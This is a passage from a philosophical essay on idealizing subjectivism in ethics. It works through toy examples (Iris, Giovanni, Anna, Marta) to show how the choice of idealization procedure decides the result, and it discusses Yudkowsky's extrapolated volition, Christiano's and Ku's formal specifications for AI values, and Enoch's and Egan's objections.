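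It is also unclear what should count as coherence. If coherence means that most orders agree, the result depends on how we count arguments. Half of the orders of A and B take Iris to 0.75. If we split A into two slightly different arguments for 0.75, four of the six possible orders take her there, although she has learned nothing new.

A reader asked Yudkowsky which influences should count in idealizing a person, and whether hitting someone with an iron rod would count as an argument. The reader also asked whether being dead and decaying was coherent. Every version of a person eventually dies, but nobody would conclude that she wanted to be dead. Agreement among the versions is evidence of what she wants only if acceptable processes produced them, and someone has to decide which processes are acceptable.

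A stricter rule avoids counting. We could call a moral judgment true for a person only if all her acceptable idealizations agree with it, and false only if they all reject it. If they disagree, it is neither. Some philosophers treat vague words such as "bald" this way. If the acceptable idealizations of Iris are the two that differ in the order of A and B, the rule gives these results.

| Judgment about how much a fish's pain matters | A first (0.75) | B first (0.25) | Result |
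|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.2 | True | True | True |
| More than 0.5 | True | False | Neither |
| Exactly 0.5 | False | False | False |
| Either 0.25 or 0.75 | True | True | True |

The rule leaves room for moral error. Iris began at 0.5, and every idealization of her rejects that figure, so she was wrong. But it is not true that her figure was too high, nor that it was too low. She can't fix the error by averaging 0.25 and 0.75, because that would take her back to 0.5. The rule also makes "either 0.25 or 0.75" true although neither figure is the true one, which is odd.

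The rule can still guide her actions. Suppose that closing a fish farm would prevent 100 units of pain in fish but harm some people. One version of Iris counts the benefit as 75 units and the other as 25. Both would close the farm if the harm to people is below 25 units, and both would keep it open if the harm is above 75. Between those figures the two versions disagree, so Iris has no right answer to discover.

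Adding idealizations can only reduce the number of settled questions. Suppose there is also an argument D, which concludes that the figure is 0.05. Iris would dismiss D if her figure were 0.5, but not after B had lowered it to 0.25. A version of her who heard B, then D, then A would end at 0.05, so it would no longer be true that the correct figure for a fish's pain is above 0.2. If the added argument were C instead of D, she would never settle, and some versions of her would happen to be at 0.5 when they stopped. The claim that the correct figure is exactly 0.5 would then no longer be false. If a person could reach almost any view by some acceptable path, this rule would leave her with almost no moral truths.

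Carlsmith thinks people are unlikely to be so changeable. He doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to making as much helium or eating as many bricks as possible. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves favours torturing cats, so he concludes that torturing cats really would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. Similarly, people who can't agree on the best voting procedure can all reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

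He also considers tolerating the remaining vagueness, as people do with the word "bald". If the unsettled cases are rare or unimportant, Yudkowsky's theory would need only a small change, to say that "right" has a definite reference in most cases but not all.

Forethought's essay suggests that vagueness would matter more as people gained the power to carry out more ambitious plans. It notes that different moral views agree about obvious improvements, such as curing easily curable diseases, but disagree about what to do once those are complete. The same could happen to the two versions of Iris. Both would stop a farmer from hurting fish for no reason. But if people could one day relieve the pain of every fish in the sea by making great sacrifices, the two versions might give opposite advice about the largest decision anyone had ever made.

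## How the choice of procedure can decide the result

Iris reached different answers because she heard the same arguments in different orders. Even without hearing new arguments, people with the same beliefs can reach different answers if they use different rules for resolving conflicts among those beliefs. An idealization procedure needs such a rule, and somebody has to choose it.

### Giovanni's three beliefs

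Giovanni, from *On the limits of idealized values*, has a conflict of this kind. His three beliefs are that:

- (a) he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child;
- (b) he may buy a suit instead of donating to save a distant child;
- (c) the two cases do not differ morally.

These can't all be true. Carlsmith doesn't say how sure Giovanni is of each, but suppose he is 90% sure of (a), 70% sure of (b) and 60% sure of (c).

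If the procedure uses a confidence rule, Giovanni would give up the belief he is least sure of, which is (c), and conclude that the cases differ and that donating is optional. If it uses a principle rule, he would keep general principles and give up judgments about particular cases. He would then keep (c), because it rests on the principle that a child's distance from us doesn't affect our duty to save her. He would give up (b), because he is less sure of it than of (a), and conclude that he has a duty to donate. If the procedure uses a feeling rule, he would distrust judgments that come from strong immediate emotions and give up (a), although it is the belief he is surest of.

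Giovanni could also lower his confidence in all three beliefs instead of giving one up completely. At least one of the three is false, so the chances of each being false must add up to at least 100%. His doubts of 10%, 30% and 40% add up to only 80%. A doubt rule could multiply each of them by 1.25, giving 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. He would then think there was a 37.5% chance that he had a duty to donate. If he weighed the stakes as Nora did, he should donate whenever neglecting a real duty would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as giving up the suit unnecessarily.

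| Rule | Belief he gives up | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule | (c) | Donating is optional |
| Principle rule | (b) | Donating is a duty |
| Feeling rule | (a) | He may let the child drown to save the suit |
| Doubt rule | None completely | There is a 37.5% chance that donating is a duty |

The result can also depend on how we list his beliefs. Suppose (c) combines four claims: that it makes no difference how far away a child is, whether Giovanni can see her, whether other people could help, or whether the danger is sudden. If he is 88% sure of each claim, and they are independent, he is about 60% sure of all four together, as before. But if we list them separately, the belief he is least sure of is (b), at 70%. Under the confidence rule, he would then give up (b) and conclude that donating is a duty, although nothing about him has changed.

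Most people would reject the feeling rule as soon as they saw its result. That seems reasonable, but they would be using a moral judgment about drowning children to choose the procedure, when the procedure was supposed to determine which of Giovanni's moral judgments to keep.

### Three ways to choose

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify one procedure over the others. The justification might not depend on the person's attitudes, or it might depend on their current attitudes or the attitudes they would have after idealization.

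Carlsmith thinks full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that needs no support from anyone's attitudes. But Giovanni could know everything about suits, ponds and malaria and still hold all three beliefs. Philosophers who want more from the procedure often add traits such as empathy, vivid imagination or calm. Carlsmith asks what could justify these additions, and why, for example, we should trust what a person thinks when calm rather than when agitated. We can call someone a good judge of the time if she gets the time right, but according to idealizing subjectivism, there is nothing for Giovanni to get right until we have chosen a procedure.

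One answer, which Carlsmith discussed with Nick Beckstead, is to borrow the methods of reasoning that work in subjects where we can check the results. If simple theories do well in physics, for example, we should prefer simple theories in ethics. Carlsmith objects that simplicity is useful in physics because the truth there is often simple. This reason doesn't apply to ethics if ethics has no independent truth.

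The history of physics doesn't clearly show how Giovanni should resolve his conflict either. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, gave up the belief that they knew of every planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers looked for another planet, but this time the theory was wrong, and Einstein replaced it. In both cases, later observations showed whether to keep the theory, but Giovanni has no similar observation to settle his conflict.

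Giovanni could instead rely on his own present preference. In Carlsmith's example, he would give up (c) if he had to choose, which agrees with the confidence rule. Letting him decide fits the idea that his values come from his own mind. But he might prefer the principle rule in a philosophy seminar and the confidence rule in a tailor's shop. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on the best voting procedure, where it doesn't help to tell them to vote on it using the best procedure.

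Even if Giovanni had a settled preference, this approach would make it infallible. Suppose he favours the confidence rule, then discovers that it would also make him give up his belief that foreigners' lives matter as much as his neighbours', because he is slightly surer of a conflicting belief about loyalty. He would probably suspect something was wrong with the rule. Carlsmith points out that people do question a procedure when it would make them lose something they cherish. But if Giovanni's preference for the rule determines what is right for him, he can't be mistaken in preferring it, and he has to give up the belief about foreigners.

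Other people's preferences can look even more clearly mistaken. Someone might favour a procedure that fixes his values early, so that he never finds out he has been living by a falsehood. Someone else might be happy to look at the pattern of pixels that can convince any viewer of anything. We want to say that these people would choose differently if they were wiser, which leads to the last of Carlsmith's options.

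If the right procedure is the one Giovanni would choose after idealization, we must already know which idealization to use to find out what he would choose. We could escape this circle by accepting any self-ratifying procedure, one that the mind it produces would endorse, but Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass. After following the confidence rule, Giovanni approves of it because he believes it led him to the correct view that donating is optional. After following the principle rule, he thinks the confidence rule would have left him neglecting a duty. Even after following the feeling rule, he is glad that sentiment no longer leads him to ruin suits. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also believe that the brainwashing had shown him what matters.

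The test does rule out some procedures. If a hypnotist gave Giovanni an absolute objection to hypnosis, Giovanni would condemn the process that gave it to him. But a more careful hypnotist would avoid this by leaving the objection out.

We could try to check each step of the procedure. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and never take a step that ten other copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. If each discussion has a thousand steps, the first round of checking takes ten million years of individual thought, and checking the checkers takes ten billion more. Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop, because any unchecked step might be a mistake and he could always add more copies or more time. This is a problem because the output is supposed to define what is valuable for him, and he can always think of a better process. The amount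 of thinking doesn't concern him, since nobody has to run the process.

Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, tries to build the procedure out of things people already do. The idea comes from Adam Smith, who noticed that we learn to see ourselves through the eyes of people who judge us. We want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so when we realize the people around us are ill-informed or have a personal stake, we imagine a spectator who is well informed and impartial. At first this spectator applies the standards of our society. In Ben-Moshe's second stage, the spectator considers everyone an act affects and can then condemn our society's practices, such as slavery.

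This gives Giovanni a procedure that is more than his current preference but doesn't come from outside human life. But the second stage depends on whose interests the spectator has to consider. Ben-Moshe holds that a slave-owner who considers only other slave-owners is limiting the group arbitrarily. The slave-owner could deny that, much as most people today leave out fish without thinking it arbitrary. Ben-Moshe defends the theory against the general charge that any such standard needs a further standard to support it, but the example of fish shows how hard that charge is to answer.

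### Where the definition starts

Yudkowsky deals with the circle by requiring a starting point. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he wrote that a person's extrapolated volition, EV_Q_P, has to grow out of her starting state, Q_P, in a definite order, with each step using only what earlier steps have defined. This means nobody can use EV_Q_P's own output to define EV_Q_P. He warned that such a calculation "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything".

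Simple arithmetic shows why. Every number satisfies the equation *x* = *x*, so the equation doesn't pick one out, and a computer that has to find *x* before it can find *x* will never finish. A definition can refer to itself if it has somewhere to stop. For example, the factorial of a whole number *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. To find the factorial of 3, a computer needs the factorial of 2, then of 1, then of 0, where it can stop and calculate 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. Without the clause about 0, it would never stop. Extrapolation needs a similar clause that specifies the person's starting state and a first definition of how to extrapolate it.

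This requirement rules out Carlsmith's circle and ends his series of checks where the procedure's author chooses. Yudkowsky admitted that this choice is open to moral challenge. The author can't ask an ideal mind to write the procedure, because "ideal" means nothing until the procedure defines it. So the author has to guess, based on their own Q_P. If Yudkowsky wrote the procedure for Giovanni, Yudkowsky's moral opinions would help determine whether Giovanni had a duty to donate.

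Whoever writes the procedure also has to decide when to record the values it starts from. One reader asked Yudkowsky to imagine that someone had reprogrammed all of humanity to like murder. An AI that had recorded people's values beforehand might stop the murders or reverse the reprogramming, while one that kept updating its record might create more people so that there could be more murders. The earlier record seems clearly better here. But an AI that recorded people's values in 1800 would have started from the values of many people who accepted slavery, and would have needed the extrapolation to correct them.

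The order of steps is also a problem when a machine acts on its results. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to predict what people would later value, but its actions would affect those values. In 2004 he was still working out how to order the steps to prevent an infinite recursion.

Yudkowsky expected the programmers' first procedure to be replaced. He called it the "initial dynamic", and its main job was to work out which procedure people would want in its place. He thought that different satisfactory starting procedures might all lead to the same replacement, or to different ones that were each best by their own standard. The machine could survey the possibilities to see whether one clearly stood out. If several remained, he was content as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". He noted that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the future, but accepted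 that the programmers' choices would matter for more than this reason. They would choose, for example, between the principle rule and the confidence rule.

### Procedures written in full

Yudkowsky's essay describes a procedure in words and leaves much of the detail for later. Other writers have tried to specify one exactly. *Indirect normativity*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the general approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. The designer specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, rather than listing them.

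In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Christiano's procedure starts with a record of a person's behaviour, including what she was responding to. The first step is to find the simplest mathematical model that fits the record and treat it as the person. The second is to work out what this simulated person would do in an imagined environment with powerful resources. The AI then adopts as its own whatever values she eventually decides on. Christiano thought that people facing a catastrophe could define an AI's values this way and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

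If Giovanni is the person, the procedure needs no rule about which of his beliefs to give up, because he decides that himself. Whoever writes the procedure still has to choose Giovanni, his environment, whether he has company, and what counts as his final answer. Giovanni might reach one conclusion in a quiet library and another in a room with a live view of a malaria ward.

Even the first step could go wrong. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses attempts to define a person by the shortest computer program that produces the right result. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of Giovanni's behaviour may consist mostly of that description. We would then have a model of the universe but have learned nothing about Giovanni.

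The simulated Giovanni might also go wrong in the second step, for example if the strange environment slowly distorted his values. One critic argued that because we can already describe such failures, the procedure can't be a definition of human values. This objection, like Sobel's criticisms of full information, is stronger against a definition than against Christiano's modest aim of finding a goal that is not terrible.

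June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, wrote a much more detailed specification called MetaEthical.AI. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to it, assumes unlimited computing power and complete causal models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The procedure is computer code that takes these models as inputs.

The first step is to find the "decision algorithm" that each brain implements, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. An algorithm passes Ku's test for a match if we always get the same decision whether we let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate the brain's present state into beliefs and preferences and then run the algorithm. When several algorithms match, the procedure favours those that summarize the brain's behaviour briefly and represent the person as coherent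 and rational. This rule is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need, and it counts against explanations on which Denny hates everything he seems to love.

The next step finds each person's rational values. People have standards for deciding what to value, as well as preferences about what to do. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the procedure simulates every possible way the person could continue from her present state and combines the values of these continuations. It gives more weight to continuations that are more likely, whose decisions better satisfy her own standards, and that have stayed closer to who she is. The last step combines different people's rational values into a single goal for the AI.

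Suppose one continuation of Giovanni concludes that donating is a duty, another concludes that it is optional, and we multiply the three weights together.

| Continuation | Likelihood | How well it meets his standards | How close it stays to him | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donating is a duty | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Donating is optional | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.270 |

The optional view has more weight. If we decide that meeting Giovanni's standards matters more, and square that column before multiplying, the totals become about 0.20 and 0.16, and the duty has more weight, even though nothing in his brain has changed.

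Ku also has to define straying from the original person, and counts a change in someone's values as a distortion if it came from something other than satisfying her own standards, such as noise or bias. One reader objected that one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku replied that the standards are in the person, and that her other standards can outweigh any one of them. This partly answers Carlsmith's worry about infallible preferences, since something else Giovanni cares about could outweigh his liking for the confidence rule. But the procedure then needs a way to decide which standard takes priority.

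Another reader noticed that the compromise between different sets of values depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose seven continuations of Giovanni rank three options, and each option gets 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Two rank donating first, keeping the money second and buying the suit last. The other five rank the suit first, donating second and keeping the money last. The suit wins by 10 points to 9. Then suppose we split "keeping the money" into keeping it in a wallet and keeping it in a bank, and every continuation ranks these two next to each other. With four options, first place is worth 3 points and second place 2, so donating wins by 16 to 15.

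The same reader pointed out that a ranking doesn't show whether to choose a middling outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to make the procedure rank gambles as well. The main benefit of writing a procedure out is that other people can find specific faults in it, as this reader did. Ku also suggested that someone who disagreed with one component could replace it with a different philosophical theory.

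Christiano's procedure simulates the whole person, so it needs fewer philosophical assumptions, but Ku objects that the simulation will include all the person's biases along with her moral reasoning. Ku's procedure tries to follow only the reasoning, so Ku has to say what separates it from bias.

Suppose somebody eventually ran Ku's procedure and it implied that donating was a duty. It is unclear whether this would give Giovanni a reason to believe that donating was a duty. Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, argue against using a theory of what moral words refer to as support for particular moral conclusions. They hold that even if we are justified in believing the premises of such an argument, the justification doesn't carry over to the conclusion. Their objection seems plausible here. If the procedure had implied that slavery was acceptable, most people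 would have concluded that the weights were wrong. They would be using their moral judgments to test the procedure, so its agreement with those judgments could not do much to support them.

### Small steps, agreement and revision

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano wrote that asking what an idealized self would judge good is a useful guide to goodness but doesn't work as a definition of it. He thought it most useful for people who are too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to think well. They could idealize themselves in small steps, with the people at each step endorsing the next. For example, they might first imagine versions of themselves who faced no risk of extinction, and then trust those versions to decide how to idealize further. This is more demanding than self-ratification, because present people have to endorse the first step.

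The first few steps are easy for Giovanni. He wants to be well rested and to know what his money would achieve, and he can want both whichever rule he favours. Later he has to choose a rule. Christiano expected this difficulty. He said that people soon fix the most obvious problems, after which the simple version of his method loses its value and they face hard questions about which idealizations are best.

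He also conceded that even the early steps involve value judgments. A person has conflicting desires, and the choice of procedure could change the balance between them. He thought this was easier to see in groups, where the early steps can change who has power. If a committee begins by giving extra votes to its best-informed members, they will have more say over its next reform. Similarly, if Giovanni spends his first year of reflection reading moral theory, his liking for general principles may have more influence over how he spends the second.

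Carlsmith agreed that it was reasonable to defer to a process of small steps. He imagined copies of himself watching over an explorer as it tried an experience that might lead it astray. One reader suggested locking several explorers in a room and reading their conclusions only if they passed a lie-detector test while denying they had encountered a dangerous idea. This might catch an explorer who knew something had gone wrong, but not one who sincerely believed it had found the truth.

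Giovanni could also run several procedures and act on the conclusions they share. The confidence and principle rules both require him to save the drowning child. Only one of them requires him to donate, but he can satisfy both by donating, because nobody wrongs anyone by doing more than duty requires. If he added the feeling rule, saving the child would no longer be required under every rule, though all three would still permit it.

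This approach favours the most demanding procedure on the list, and it fails if two demanding procedures conflict. Suppose that, under another procedure, Giovanni must spend the same money on his elderly parents. He can no longer satisfy every procedure, so he has to decide which ones belong on the list or how much each should count. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that the advice will depend on which council of imaginary advisers is consulted and how.

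Yudkowsky put more trust in keeping the first choice of procedure revisable. If extrapolation showed that people would not want his machine to act on extrapolated wishes at all, it would replace its procedure or shut down. He therefore wanted to avoid irreversible first steps. For example, he rejected a first procedure that followed each individual's volition, because individuals acting separately could never redesign the rules for how their wishes interacted.

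If Giovanni's confidence rule deletes (c) from his mind, he can't undo the step, because he will have no trace of the belief that might have made him reconsider. The doubt rule lets him change his mind later. Suppose he reads an argument that he would be twice as likely to find convincing if (b) were the false belief. If it convinces him, the chance that he has a duty to donate rises from 37.5% to about 55%. If he had already given that possibility a probability of zero, no such argument could have raised it.

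Some procedure still has to judge the proposed revisions. If the principle rule is used to judge changes to itself, it will favor those that protect general principles, so the author's first choice may keep influencing later ones. Yudkowsky's essay describes several rules he thought would make the world a good place to live, such as keeping its basic laws few enough for people to learn. He left them out of the first procedure because they were guesses, and because it would be easier for later versions to add such rules than to remove them.

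## Why idealize, and whether the result could still be wrong

Giovanni needs to choose an idealization procedure only if he has a reason to idealize. He could instead act on his current beliefs. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks values depend on people's attitudes should want to improve those attitudes first.

### The watch

Someone who checks the time on her watch can make it more reliable by cleaning it and charging its battery. This helps because the time doesn't depend on her watch, which may show the wrong time if the battery is weak. Suppose instead that the watch determined the time, so that it was four o'clock whenever the watch showed four. Whatever it showed would then be correct, even if it had stopped, and she would have no reason to charge the battery.

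Enoch argues that idealizing subjectivists can't say that better-informed attitudes are more accurate about what is valuable, in the way that a clean watch is more accurate about the time. This is because they hold that Ruth's attitudes make things valuable for her, rather than detecting existing values.

Sobel describes two other reasons to idealize that Enoch considers and rejects. One is that idealized desires give more believable results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that philosophers could invent many theories with believable results. Without some further reason to idealize, they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit answers they already accept.

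David Lewis gives the other reason to idealize. When people aren't sure whether something is good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, so idealization extends what they already do. Enoch answers that they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, in independent facts about value that imagining something more fully helps them detect. Their habit doesn't support a theory that denies there are such facts.

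Enoch concludes that these theories face a dilemma. Basing a theory on actual desires is well motivated but gives hopeless results. Idealizing the desires improves the results, but leaves the theory without a good motivation. He allows that revisionary theories, which treat ordinary thinking about value as partly confused and keep as much of it as they can, may escape the dilemma.

### A perfect forecast

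Sobel replies that an uninformed desire can be at fault even if there are no independent facts about value, because there are facts about what each option would be like. Someone who has these facts wrong wants the option as she imagines it, not as it is. Idealization corrects this by giving her what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might ask her to clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or thinking that any of them should, because they only want her to judge what each flavour is really like.

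Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, since critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch thinks the appeal of theories of this kind is that they connect a person's good to the person as she is now, so they should start from her actual desires. Sobel answers that people don't usually find their better-informed desires alien. For example, a visitor who asks which local restaurants are good isn't worried that the answer will make her want something she doesn't want yet.

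A referee objected that the taster in the ice cream example may have wanted enjoyment all along, and only learns from the test which flavour will provide it. The test would then correct a mistake about means, like Alfred's mistake about his robot puppy, and leave her terminal values unchanged. The philosopher Donald Hubin has a similar theory, which counts only people's actual desires for things for their own sake. If someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, this suggests she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel points out that Enoch can't rely on this theory, because Enoch also challenges Hubin to explain why only some desires should count. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but other critics can still make the objection.

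Sobel's reply also justifies only as much idealization as an accurate forecast requires. It supports telling Fred which box holds the diamond, but not making him calmer, more consistent or less hateful, unless these changes help him see what his options are like. Sobel himself doubted in 1994 that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to her.

Another reply compares value to colour. Suppose that being red is just looking red to people. We could still specify that they must have normal eyesight and see the thing in daylight, even though daylight doesn't reveal any redness beyond how the thing looks. So a property can depend only on the responses people have in certain conditions. But people disagree about which conditions are right for judging values, as Giovanni's competing rules show, whereas they broadly agree about the conditions for judging colours.

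Enoch was not persuaded, and answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### The question and the answer

If Yudkowsky's theory is right, we can have the same reason to idealize that the watch's owner has to charge the battery. On this theory, a person's mind determines which question she is asking about what to do, but her opinions don't determine the answer. She is like a watch that can be switched between London and Tokyo time. The switch determines which city's time the watch should show, but the watch doesn't affect the time in either city, so its owner still has a reason to charge the battery.

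This answers Enoch when a person has a definite question and makes a mistake in working it out, as the tired judge did. It is less convincing when an improvement might change her question. If the procedure gives her ten times as many neurons, it could be charging the battery or moving the switch. To know which, we would need to find out how the switch was set, and we can't do that from her behaviour alone.

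A defender also can't give this reply under Arbital's formal definition, where "right" means whatever results from extrapolating a person's mind. The result is then correct because the extrapolation produced it, as if a watch reading four o'clock made it four o'clock, and Enoch can ask why anyone should extrapolate at all. The defender could use Sobel's reply to justify adding knowledge. She could also say that the theory is revisionary, since it already drops the belief that a valid moral argument should persuade anyone who understands it.

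Someone could still be wrong after ideal reflection if her question has an answer before anyone extrapolates her mind, because even a greatly improved version of her might get it wrong. If the extrapolation defines the answer, she can't be wrong once the extrapolation is complete.

### Egan's argument

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan raised a problem for Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism that concerns errors reflection can't remove. Blackburn is an expressivist, so he thinks that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval, not describing a moral fact. Quasi-realists also want to make sense of what people ordinarily say about morality, including "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken." This is difficult because attitudes don't seem like things that can be mistaken. If Anna wants the cat to be on the mat and it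 isn't, she may be disappointed, but she hasn't made an error.

Blackburn's explanation is that people admire qualities such as being informed, sensitive, imaginative and coherent. Anna knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to think she never does. When she says her opinion about eating meat might be mistaken, she is worrying that she would change her mind if she improved in these ways.

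Egan calls a person's belief stable if she would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement.

1. If Anna isn't smug, she can't know in advance of any evidence that she is immune to a kind of moral error that others can make.
2. Other people can have stable moral beliefs that are mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, gives the example of an imaginary Caligula who is perfectly coherent and believes in torturing people. Nothing he would regard as an improvement could change his mind.
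3. Anna can't have a stable moral belief that is mistaken. If it were mistaken, some improvement would remove it, but if it is stable, no improvement would.
4. Anna therefore knows in advance that she is immune to a kind of error that Caligula makes, so she is smug after all.

Anna judges everyone's improvements by her own standards. The table shows the result, supposing that her belief about meat is unstable.

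| Belief | Survives every change its holder would endorse | Survives every change Anna would endorse | Might be mistaken, in Anna's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula's belief that torture is permissible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna's belief that torture is wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anna's belief that eating meat is permissible | No | No | Yes |

For Caligula's belief, the two middle columns can differ, but for Anna's beliefs they are always the same.

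### Replies to Egan

Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that a person would regard as improvements. Blackburn accepts that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but he denies that it must be true if it survives every change its holder could recognize as an improvement. Anna can therefore worry that she is too narrow-minded to recognize some improvements.

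Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn hadn't explained what state of mind Anna would be in if she had this worry. For an expressivist, to judge that a change is an improvement is to approve of it. So the changes Anna approves of are the same ones she considers improvements, and it is hard to see how she could consistently think that her belief would survive one set but not the other.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, answers Egan by distinguishing what would happen from what could. Someone can be confident that her pen would fall if she dropped it, without completely ruling out that a fairy would hold it up. Similarly, Anna can believe that no improvement would make her stop thinking that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, but allow a tiny chance that one might. She contradicts herself only if she is certain that no improvement possibly could. Ridge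 thinks such certainty would be smug, but that this would be Anna's fault, not expressivism's. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) also answers Egan by considering what kind of vice smugness is.

Bex-Priestley thinks Egan's main point holds despite these replies. Even if Anna isn't certain that any of her beliefs are stable, expressivism commits her to thinking that if one of them is stable, it is true, which a moral realist doesn't have to think.

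To explain stability, Bex-Priestley imagines a hall full of increasingly admirable observers. Anna most admires Irene, who is better informed and more sensitive than Anna. Irene admires Jon, and Jon admires Karen. The series might end with Edna, who sees no way to improve herself, or it might go on forever or lead back to Irene. One of Anna's beliefs is stable if all the observers on her path share it. Caligula's path might end with someone who also sees no way to improve herself but approves of torture.

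Bex-Priestley accepts the conclusion that Egan finds smug, but doesn't think it will make Anna arrogant. Anna can doubt every moral belief she has and think that many people are better at ethics than she is. She only has to deny that she has a false belief that no improvement she accepted could correct. This seems a modest assumption, since anyone who tries to improve her moral views has to hope improvement is possible.

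### What carries over to the theory of computation

Yudkowsky thinks moral claims describe the output of a computation, so he is not an expressivist. But Arbital's definition has the same consequence that Bex-Priestley draws from expressivism. If one of Anna's moral beliefs would survive her extrapolation, it is true, at least as she uses the word "right".

The asymmetry between Anna and Caligula is less worrying on this theory. Anyone who says "I am here" is correct, and nobody thinks this is smug, because "here" refers to a different place for each speaker. Similarly, if Caligula uses "right" for the output of his own extrapolation, his use of the word has the same immunity as Anna's.

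This deals with the smugness, but it means that Caligula may be telling the truth when he says that torture is right. Anna can answer that torture isn't right, but she would then be talking about the output of a different computation. Bex-Priestley considers a similar position for expressivists, calls it "quasi-relativism", and rejects it because Caligula is wrong. Readers who agree will have the same objection to Yudkowsky's theory.

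Blackburn's reply works better for Yudkowsky than for Blackburn. On Yudkowsky's theory, the improvements that count are those that follow from Anna's starting state, and she may fail to recognize some of them. So there can be a fact about whether she has refused an improvement. Yudkowsky can also use Ridge's reply, which depends on the idea that people can be more or less confident of a moral claim. Ridge admits that this confidence is hard for expressivists to explain, but Yudkowsky can treat it as uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

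### Stubborn mistakes

Chappell worries that a man who stops listening to arguments could never count as wrong. That worry is about people who refuse correction now, before any idealization. Suppose Walter believes that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, but also that his servants' children don't deserve schooling because their parents are servants. He ignores anyone who points out the conflict. Yudkowsky can say that Walter is wrong whether or not he would ever admit it. Arbital's procedure makes a person better at judging whether arguments are valid, so an extrapolated Walter would notice the contradiction and give up at least one of these beliefs.

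This answers Chappell's example, but not every kind of stubbornness. Walter could remove the contradiction by deciding that some people should suffer for an accident of birth. If nothing else in his mind would ever lead him to reconsider, denying the children schooling would be "right" as he uses the word.

People can also become more stubborn over time, and Arbital ties "right" to a person's mind at a single moment. Suppose Walter was open to argument at twenty but isn't at sixty. What he does at sixty might be wrong according to an extrapolation of his mind at twenty, but right according to an extrapolation of his mind at sixty. His critics could then say he was wrong by their standards or by those he had when he was young, but not by those he has now.

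### A cruel ideal self

Stubborn people resist an improvement that we would welcome, but a kind person could choose an idealization procedure that makes her worse. Suppose Marta, a nurse who can't bear to see anyone in pain, chooses a procedure that gives her every fact, makes her beliefs consistent and lets her think for a thousand years. At the end, she enjoys other people's suffering and sees no reason not to cause it.

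Yudkowsky could reply that the procedure must have gone wrong. Marta's horror of cruelty is a large part of her starting state, so anything that turned her into a sadist was probably more like a murder pill than an argument. This is a reasonable guess, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. If a defender rejected any procedure just because it led to cruelty, she would be using a moral standard that didn't come from the procedure. Enoch would then be right to suspect that idealizers adjust their theories to get the answers they want.

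Marta could also use Yudkowsky's own argument that nobody could make it good to slaughter babies by carving new words on a stone tablet. She may be just as sure that cruelty would still be wrong if her idealized self approved of it, which gives her a reason to doubt that her idealized self defines what is right. A defender can answer that nobody can change the output of a computation, unlike the words on a tablet. But Marta doesn't know what the output is, so she can still wonder what she ought to do if it turns out to be cruel.

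### Finding values or choosing them

A moral realist would say that the idealized Marta is wrong, because she has learned everything except that cruelty is bad. Most people would want to say this about her and about Caligula. Realism also lets Anna admit that she could reflect perfectly and still miss the truth, and it gives her a reason to idealize, since there is something for her reflection to get right.

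But a realist has to explain why we should trust the actual Marta over the idealized one. Calling the idealized Marta cruel doesn't help, because she could call the actual Marta squeamish. Bex-Priestley asks how realists know that the faulty moral faculties are Caligula's and not their own. If ideal reflection can miss the truth, it is unclear what else people could use to find it.

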